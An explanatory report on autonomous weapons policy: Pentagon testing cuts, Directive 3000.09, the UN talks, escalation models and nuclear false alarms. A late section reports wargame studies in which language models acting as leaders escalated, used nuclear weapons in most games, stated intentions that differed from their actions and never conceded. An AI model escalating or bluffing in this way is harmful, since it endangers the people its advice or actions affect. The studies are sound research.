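The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent check on new weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any work the law did not require. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and some remaining staff now assess weapons outside their expertise. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults.

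The gap is widest in a fast-track buying route called the middle tier of acquisition. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO (2026) that the armed services might use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The office is shrinking, which gives its staff a reason to raise this concern, but the count of 15 programmes does not depend on their opinion.

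Testing can be faster without being worse. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares the Pentagon with leading companies that test a product repeatedly while they develop it, and makes 13 recommendations for adopting such methods. Repeated tests suit software that changes often, if someone outside the development team checks the results.

The auditors also surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, since such work is meant to find risks. More worryingly, three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The division that teaches the Pentagon's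 AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

### What a weapons review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers normally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, whether forces can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment.

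Unlike a rifle, an automatic system relies partly on software to aim, so the lawyers reviewing it need the engineers' test results. They need to know the false alarm rate, the test conditions and the traffic the system will meet in service, as well as the overall hit rate. They also judge the weapon by its expected use, so a review that approved a gun for firing at missiles over the open sea would give little support for switching on a mode against small boats near a fishing port.

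Under the protocol, each state reviews its own weapons, need not publish the result, and faces no fixed penalty for a careless review. Many parties have no regular review procedure. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy. Its directive requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon that its forces acquire or modify.

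### The classes of weapon in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, and a weapon's class helps determine who must approve it.

| Class | The operator's part | Example | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Not required if the system has no autonomous mode |
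| Operator-supervised autonomous | Switches the system on, watches, and can stop it | Phalanx in automatic mode | Not required for several kinds of defence |
| Autonomous without supervision | Switches the system on | A sentry gun left to fire by itself | Required, except for non-lethal measures such as jamming equipment |

A "specific" group is one the operator has picked out, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general type, such as any tank of a certain model. An Aegis rule to engage every fast, low track within 30 kilometres describes a general type, so it makes the system autonomous under the directive, however carefully the captain wrote it.

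Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises a harder case. An operator sends drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. The same problem could arise in defence if an operator approved shots at a group of approaching drones and the group then mixed with other aircraft.

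All three classes must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. According to a 2018 American paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level varies with the weapon, the place and even the function within one weapon. Judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so it does not require manual control. US policy therefore does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

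Such flexibility is sensible for rules that cover both tank protection and long-range missiles, but it also means that nobody can fail the standard unless a more specific one accompanies it. The directive does contain some more specific requirements. A system must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or it must stop or request instructions. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, and it must give clear feedback on its status. USS Gettysburg's watch team did not know that the ship's IFF was down on the night of the accident, so the ship did not meet the feedback requirement, regardless of whether the captain's judgement was sound.

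### The exemption for defensive systems

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Two of the three, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same both times. Before fielding, they and the under secretary for acquisition must confirm, among other things, that realistic tests included possible enemy action, that crews have shown they can use judgement, and that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but must now tell Congress.

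Most of the systems in the preceding sections do not need this review. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend occupied bases and crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they engage only equipment. These systems still need tests, legal review and the usual approvals for buying a weapon. The exemption is reasonable because armed forces have used such weapons for decades, the attacks leave little time to respond, and missiles carry no people.

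Patriot's record is the best argument against the exemption from senior review. In 2003 Patriot was a supervised system that defended forces against sudden attacks, and it killed three allied aircrew even though it was supposed to fire only at missiles. The directive does not limit "materiel" targets to uncrewed ones, so a crewed aircraft could also qualify. A senior review might not have prevented those losses, but it would have required officials to examine the risk to friendly aircraft.

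The directive defines a "supervised" system as one whose operators can stop engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A tank crew cannot stop an individual shot by the tank's protection system, so the system qualifies only if the damage from one wrong shot counts as acceptable. That is easier to argue for a blast in an empty field than for one beside a column of infantry.

In 2012 the exemption covered only the defence of occupied installations and crewed platforms. The 2023 version added the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. For these, it omits the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack, so the exemption is worded more loosely for protecting machines than for protecting people. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, described the 2023 version as "clarifications and refinements" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for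 development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, but this addition widened the exemption.

### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on how forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. In a chapter on the future, the doctrine predicts a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it while a person monitors. It says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere it warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible. The doctrine is mainly about planning attacks, and its forecast does not authorise any weapon.

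The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But when Phalanx or Patriot runs in automatic mode, no human is in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase. If the Pentagon does not count those weapons as AI because they mostly follow fixed rules, then its assurance does not cover automatic weapons it already has.

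President Trump ordered a broader change on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for standard test methods. It also requires AI that people can monitor and correct, and bars companies from materially changing a military AI system without the government's approval. This approval rule helps with testing, because an unannounced change could invalidate earlier results.

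A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace. He warned in a letter that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An enemy could therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, and whether it had briefed the allies that host such weapons. He gives no example of such a trick working, but a decoy designed to waste an interceptor could also draw fire toward a civilian area, so testers should check for that risk.

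The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no update to the 2023 directive had become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for a planned drone command. The milestones listed in the article do not include the directive. The Pentagon may have updated the directive without publishing it, since it kept the April doctrine quiet. By law, however, the secretary must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

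The planned command could affect testing before a new directive does. The command is due to begin work by October 2027, and the office preparing it will try out a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. That command would then help to judge weapons it had wanted, just after the independent test office had lost much of its staff.

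### Shorter reviews for weapons against drones

Hegseth did change the approval of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that his memo of 28 September tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. It mainly concerns the defence of American bases and other sites at home. The Pentagon's announcement, which appeared in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, gives the main changes:

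- Lawyers should generally finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should grant interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.
- A refusal needs a written reason, and if officials have not answered within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office.

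Hegseth's counter-drone memo does not change the rules on when forces may use these systems. A corrected version of 5 November directs officials to record every delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Much of this is reasonable, since drones threaten bases and a second service gains little by repeating a sound test of the same jammer. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that passive sensors and other non-weapon equipment will no longer face extensive legal review, which should free lawyers for harder cases.

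The risk is that reviewers will treat moving a system to a busier area as the same use. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the share of engagements that hit friends depends heavily on how many friendly craft are nearby. Accurate test results from a desert base could therefore be misleading for a base beside an airport. Reviewers should treat a large change in local traffic as a material change. The paperwork also favors approval, because an official who refuses has to explain why in writing and have the refusal recorded as a risk. Including a written estimate of the likely wrong engagements with each approval would partly offset this.

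### British, Chinese, Russian and Israeli policy

None of these four governments has adopted a policy that rules out supervised missile defences. They differ mainly in how they describe human control and whether they want a treaty.

Britain's main policy statement, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement may be supervision while the weapon operates or limits that people set beforehand, so the policy can allow a ship's gun in automatic mode. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, and its military lawyers carry out the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires.

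China told the UN experts in 2018 that an unacceptable autonomous weapon would be lethal, involve no human at any stage, be impossible to stop, have indiscriminate effects and learn by itself in ways that exceed people's expectations. Almost nothing in service meets all five conditions, and any weapon with an off switch falls outside the definition. In a 2022 paper, China added a class of acceptable weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this requirement would be hard to meet for a system that fires within half a second.

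In its papers for the UN experts, Russia has described autonomous weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed devices, other than munitions, that work without an operator's involvement. This definition excludes any system with a human supervisor. Russia accepts that people should be able to step in and switch a system off, but it wants each state to decide how, and it considers existing law sufficient.

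Israel has told the experts that human judgement will always be part of the process over a weapon's whole life. That wording lets people exercise this judgement during design or planning, as they must with Trophy. Israel, too, prefers existing law to a new treaty. Most of these papers are several years old, and they describe what governments say they accept, not how crews set their equipment.

### The UN definition and defensive systems

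States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. Its experts decide by consensus, so any state can block a text. In 2023 governments asked them to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. At the experts' meeting in September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

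The experts adopted their non-binding report on the night of 4 September 2026. Some accounts date it to the 5th because the chair stopped the clock and the talks ran past midnight. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator.

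The definition does not exempt defensive systems. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. Setting target types in advance does not take a system outside the definition, although choosing one particular formation does. Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode can destroy a crewed aircraft, so they appear to be covered even if their owners use them only against missiles. The Pentagon's rules, by contrast, exempt systems based on how forces intend to use them.

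Weapons that can hit only munitions are harder to classify. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), expressly included systems used only to damage objects. The final version puts loss of life in the main sentence. Trophy targets rockets, but its blast could kill a soldier nearby. It is debatable whether that counts as engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life.

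A weapon is not unlawful just because the text covers it, since the text mostly sets out limits and precautions. Turkey still put on record that it reads the text as allowing self-protection within limits a person has authorised beforehand, and denied that the references to human control create any new standard. Other states with automatic defences could adopt the same reading.

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the final text covers components "operating together". The chair considered the meaning unchanged, but Sari thinks the new wording may cover much more. In a modern air defence network, one radar may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the combination can change with every shot. A sensor that is not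 a weapon might then need an Article 36 review because it could send data to one. Such reviews would be a burden, but there is a case for them because bad tracks from another unit helped to cause the second Patriot loss in 2003.

Campaigners were disappointed. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. According to the same report, the United States wanted more flexibility on human judgement, and both it and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding rules. Lex International, a foundation that supports a treaty, also counted India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations and named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leading supporters, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

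### An instrument by 2028

In November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. They must also recommend its legal force, and a binding protocol remains possible. Most countries wanted binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

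Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. A News reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution a month earlier. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch were more critical.

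Supporters of a treaty have a majority, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires consensus. They could negotiate elsewhere, as the states behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty did. The resulting treaty could be stricter and quicker to agree, but the countries with the most advanced automatic weapons would probably not join. Staying in the CCW keeps those countries in the negotiations but lets any one of them block an agreement.

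### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was more general and called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control".

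The two descriptions are compatible, and an automatic defence can easily meet both. A captain who switches on a gun at the start of a watch is involved in what it later does, and a person who can turn it off has some control over it. A written agreement would have to specify whether a person must approve each shot, and for which targets, to have a practical effect.

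## How automated responses could start or widen a war

No war on the public record began with a shot from an automated defence, but such systems could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended. A written agreement between the United States and China on human approval would matter most in the first minutes of such a crisis, when weapons are already reacting and leaders do not yet know why.

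### Five ways a crisis could grow

A false alarm can set off a real attack. If a faulty radar shows a raid that does not exist and the system only fires interceptors, the mistake costs money. If the system also strikes the place the raid seemed to come from, it may kill people there and give their government a reason to retaliate.

Two automatic systems can react to each other even when both work correctly. For example, rival navies might program their patrol drones to approach any vessel that comes near and jam it once it is within ten kilometres. Each drone's approach would then trigger the other's rule, so both would close in and start jamming. If either navy also had a rule that treats jamming as an attack, shooting would follow.

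Automation can also leave leaders less time to decide. They may learn of a clash only after the two sides' systems have responded to each other several times, and if they believe the enemy's systems will act within seconds, waiting for better information looks riskier.

The other side may assume that someone ordered an automatic act. Iran's government treated the destruction of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 as deliberate, and a satellite that fails during a crisis may appear to have been attacked. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India took two days to say publicly that the launch was an accident. Pakistan protested but did not strike back. If Pakistan had automatically struck the launch site of any missile from India, a battle would have started within minutes.

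Finally, a state may give up the power to stop its weapons on purpose, because a threat is easier to believe when nobody can call it off. *Out of the loop* (2025), by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, compares this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. (Schmitt and Thurnher's legal article has the same title.)

### A simple model of two systems reacting

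Whether an exchange between two systems grows or dies out depends on whether each reply is larger than the act before it. Suppose each side answers at *k* times the force it perceives, and perceives it correctly. Then:

Force after *n* exchanges = first act × *k*ⁿ

With *k* = 1.2, the tenth reply is about six times the first act. With *k* = 0.8, it is about a tenth.

Whether an exchange escalates depends as much on how accurately each side perceives an attack as on how its systems are programmed to respond. A cautious state might program its systems to respond with 0.9 times the force they detect. If its sensors overestimate each attack by a third, the systems will respond with 1.2 times the force used against them, and the exchange will still escalate.

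The table starts from *k* = 1.2 and applies different rules.

| Rule | What happens to *k* | Force at the tenth exchange (first act = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 1.2 | 6.2 |
| No reply may exceed three times the first act | 1.2 until the seventh exchange, then 1 | 3 |
| An hour's delay before each reply | Stays at 1.2 | 6.2, ten hours later |
| The same delay, and leaders hold replies to 0.8 after the third exchange | Falls from 1.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
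| One side only intercepts | 0 for that side | 0 |

A cap limits the damage, but the fighting continues at the capped level. A delay helps only if people use the time to correct a mistake or choose a smaller reply.

An "intercept only" rule, which lets automated systems shoot down incoming missiles but not strike back, prevents automated escalation even if only one side adopts it. Destroying an incoming missile does no harm to the other side's people or territory, so it doesn't give that side's automated systems an attack to respond to, although its leaders may still decide to attack again. The rule fails if the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, because shooting it down could start a new exchange of fire.

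A state can make an exchange of attacks shrink without reducing its response to zero. If one side replies with 1.2 times the force used against it and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96. After ten replies, five from each side, the force is about four-fifths of its starting level. Against an opponent that replies at 1.2, any ratio below 0.83 makes the exchange shrink.

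The model leaves out much of what happens in real conflicts. The first death or the first strike on a homeland can change *k* abruptly. A very strong reply may frighten an opponent into stopping. Launchers run out of ammunition, and allies join in. AI could also change how states judge each other's strength before any shooting. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as another possible route to inadvertent escalation. Nobody has measured *k* for a real pair of states, so the model is useful for comparing rules but cannot forecast a war.

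### Flash wars and stock markets

Paul Scharre's comparison with the stock market is the best-known argument about machines reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes, though most of the value returned the same afternoon. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that a "flash war" would be far worse, because battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that regulators have since installed to halt trading when a price moves too fast. He repeated the comparison on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he asked whether military systems might escalate faster than people could control.

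The crash supports part of this argument. Each trading program followed its own rules, and no single firm chose the result. An exchange's software helped by stopping trading for five seconds, after which prices in the main futures market began to recover.

But that exchange could stop every trader at once, and no one can do that to two armies. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most absurd trades afterwards, but deaths are irreversible. These differences make a flash war worse than a crash, while others make it less likely. A trade takes milliseconds, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. A flash war also requires systems that strike the enemy's forces by themselves, and most fielded automatic defences shoot only at incoming weapons. Two such defences facing each other across a border would do nothing until somebody attacked.

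Some writers expect armies to adopt automated response systems because their rivals do. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans speak of "hyperwar". It adds that people might then struggle to limit or end a war. A ceasefire would have to reach every unit still following its old instructions.

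*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which states guard their borders with fleets of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough during negotiations tighten the rules for defending territory and write them into the drones' software. The rules cover little at first, but the counterattacks are too strong, so each one crosses another of the enemy's red lines. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak to their own public. The fighting spreads until it kills almost everyone.

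Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility and give no probability. The ending requires the drones to keep fighting long after their factories and bases would probably have been destroyed. The political step is more believable and needs no futuristic technology. A leader can win applause by announcing a stricter rule in peacetime, when doing so has no immediate downside, and the same rule raises *k* in the next crisis. An expiry date would help, because the leader could then let the rule lapse without announcing a retreat.

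### Settings as signals

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The human players set their forces to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals of de-escalation.

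This single exploratory game shows that such escalation can happen, but not how often it would. Using settings as signals is still worrying because an enemy can't see them. A navy that switches to automatic mode as a warning has to announce it or hope that spies notice. If the enemy never finds out, the navy has increased its risk of accidents without deterring anyone. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation observes in its discussion of the RAND game that states will now have to deter machines as well as people. A machine following a fixed rule can't be frightened, so this kind of deterrence has to work beforehand, on whoever writes the rule.

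Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether giving up control makes a nuclear threat more believable. In 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Every participant first read a vague warning to NATO, then read that President Putin had threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO joined in with missiles or strike aircraft. Half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and half that a computer would launch automatically. The automatic threat raised participants' estimates of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points more than the threat that left the decision to Putin. Of those who read the automatic threat, 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9% of those told that Putin would decide.

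Participants in that experiment read a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence in a second study of about 1,060 people and a third study of 117 members of the British parliament. They describe the advantage of automation across all three studies as somewhat inconsistent. Participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would rarely have such confirmation, so the true effect may well be weaker.

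A state that automated such a threat would also endanger itself. If the system had a 1% chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 20 years would be 18%. Members of the public saw a greater risk of accidents with the automatic system, but the members of parliament did not.

### Language models in the role of leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also run wargames in which language models, the technology behind chatbots, make the decisions. In the first widely cited study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models and ran each one ten times from each starting situation. In each run, a single model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

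In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this game with a small model, Mistral-7B, to test whether users could make it escalate less. Actions scored from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attack, and the average was 6.37 with the normal settings. Nearly eliminating randomness in the model's answers lowered the average by 48%, to 3.33. Prompting the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted lowered it by 57% from the normal settings, to 2.76. The model took no nuclear actions with that prompt, but it had taken only about six across ten runs without it.

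Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support this. They tested one model in one scenario, and even with the best prompt the countries were more aggressive on the last day than on average. The score also does not measure whether a country protected its interests, so a model that surrendered at once would have done very well. The study does establish that the models' aggression in the 2024 game came partly from how the researchers had set them up.

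*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, for a total of 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that could differ from its action. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

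Some scenarios in Payne's games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story, but the result fits the concern about leaders who feel they have to act now.

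Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way. It had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents needed to escalate the conflict only a little further. A malfunction is probably most dangerous when both sides are already close to all-out war.

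The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though some threatened it in more than a fifth of their answers.

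Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than single decisions. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of independent decisions would use them at least once in about a quarter of 15-turn games. That is still far below Payne's figures, and the rest of the gap may come from the model having an opponent and a game to win.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know whether the answer was typical. The study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent or more peaceful.

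These games are relevant to the staff work around a ship's gun. If a language model advised an admiral on whether to put the fleet in automatic mode, the admiral should know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The games have little bearing on the gun itself. Phalanx applies fixed tests of speed and path, so it cannot bluff or consider its country's reputation, and it has no prompt that could be reworded in calmer terms.

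### How automation can calm a crisis

Automated defences can also remove a reason to fight by preventing deaths that the public would want to avenge. This may partly explain Israel's small reply to Iran's attack in April 2024. An attacker whose missiles all fail has still made its point publicly, and both governments may then find it easier to stop fighting.

Uncrewed aircraft may have a similar effect. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave teams of security professionals similar crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The teams that lost a drone retaliated less, but players were also more willing to send drones on dangerous missions.

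In a real case on 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was over international waters, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then cancelled them, by his account ten minutes before they were due. American officials told reporters that the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit a crewed American aircraft flying nearby but chose not to.

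Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, killing about 25 people. After a crowd stormed the American embassy compound in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces 12 days after the contractor's death. That one death led to far more violence than the loss of an expensive drone had in June. But the embassy attack and other events also influenced Trump, so the two cases cannot prove that the lack of a crew prevented fighting in June.

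The strongest reply to this argument is that states will get into more fights if they risk losing machines rather than people. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect autonomous weapons to make wars politically easier to start, even if they kill fewer civilians. For example, if five incidents a year involve crewed aircraft and each has a 10% chance of leading to serious fighting, there will be an average of 0.5 serious fights a year. If drones cut the chance to 2% but states send them on so many missions that there are 30 incidents a year, the average rises to 0.6. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people will probably still have to suffer and die before leaders make peace.

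This objection applies less to interceptors than to drones on patrol, because interceptors kept at home do not create incidents by flying near another country's coast.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear forces have the longest experience of automatic warnings that demand a quick decision. On 9 November 1979 computers at the air defence command NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the screens according to papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. According to the official report in the archive's collection, somebody had inadvertently fed a test scenario into the live warning system. As designed, the system then automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

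The response began before anyone had confirmed an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Satellites showed no missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data appeared for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to be confident there was no attack. Moscow later complained to Washington. A Soviet officer who saw American bombers preparing to take off could not have known that a test tape was the reason.

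More false alarms followed in 1980, some caused by worn-out computer chips. Sources disagree about which alarm almost led Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to telephone President Carter. The National Security Archive links the episode to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980, when the computers showed 2,200 missiles. According to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter after the 1980 alarms that the automated parts of the system would sometimes give misleading information, but that nobody would take an irreversible step based only on ambiguous computer data.

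In a famous incident on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found no visual sign of them and reported the warning as a false alarm. An investigation later found that the software had misread difficult lighting. In the popular version, Petrov kept the warning from his superiors and prevented a nuclear war.

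Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger of the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically and Petrov's assessment followed it, so he did not hold it back. If senior officers had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which connects the launch system but does not order a launch. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On this account, the procedure gave more protection than Petrov's judgement did, which is encouraging because states can copy a procedure.

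Podvig also describes a less familiar error from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed. He explains that operators knew their equipment was unreliable and so distrusted odd signals. More accurate warning systems should produce fewer false alarms, but they may also make crews more likely to believe the ones that remain.

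### What is disputed about Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes it based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. The General Staff would switch it on with a message containing part of the unlock codes. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the link to the General Staff was lost, the system would launch special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting orders that would fire the missiles below without any action by local crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket launched a long-range missile this way.

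Writers mainly disagree about the role of the people in the bunker. Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a chain of if-then tests that ended by giving whoever was on duty there the power to launch. In that version, a person would decide whether to launch, probably alone and with very little information.

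Podvig agrees that no outsider knows how much freedom the team had. But he cites Soviet documents indicating that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, that the idea lacked support among the leadership, and that the system never ran that way. The documents are better evidence on that point than interviews, but they concern the Soviet period and do not show how Russia operates the system now.

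Perimeter may have reduced one risk of a mistaken launch, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. Under the automatic plan, Moscow would have told its enemy when it switched the system on, to discourage an attack on the leadership. An enemy must know about such a system to be deterred by it, although even a secret one can reassure its owners.

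### Pledges to keep nuclear decisions human

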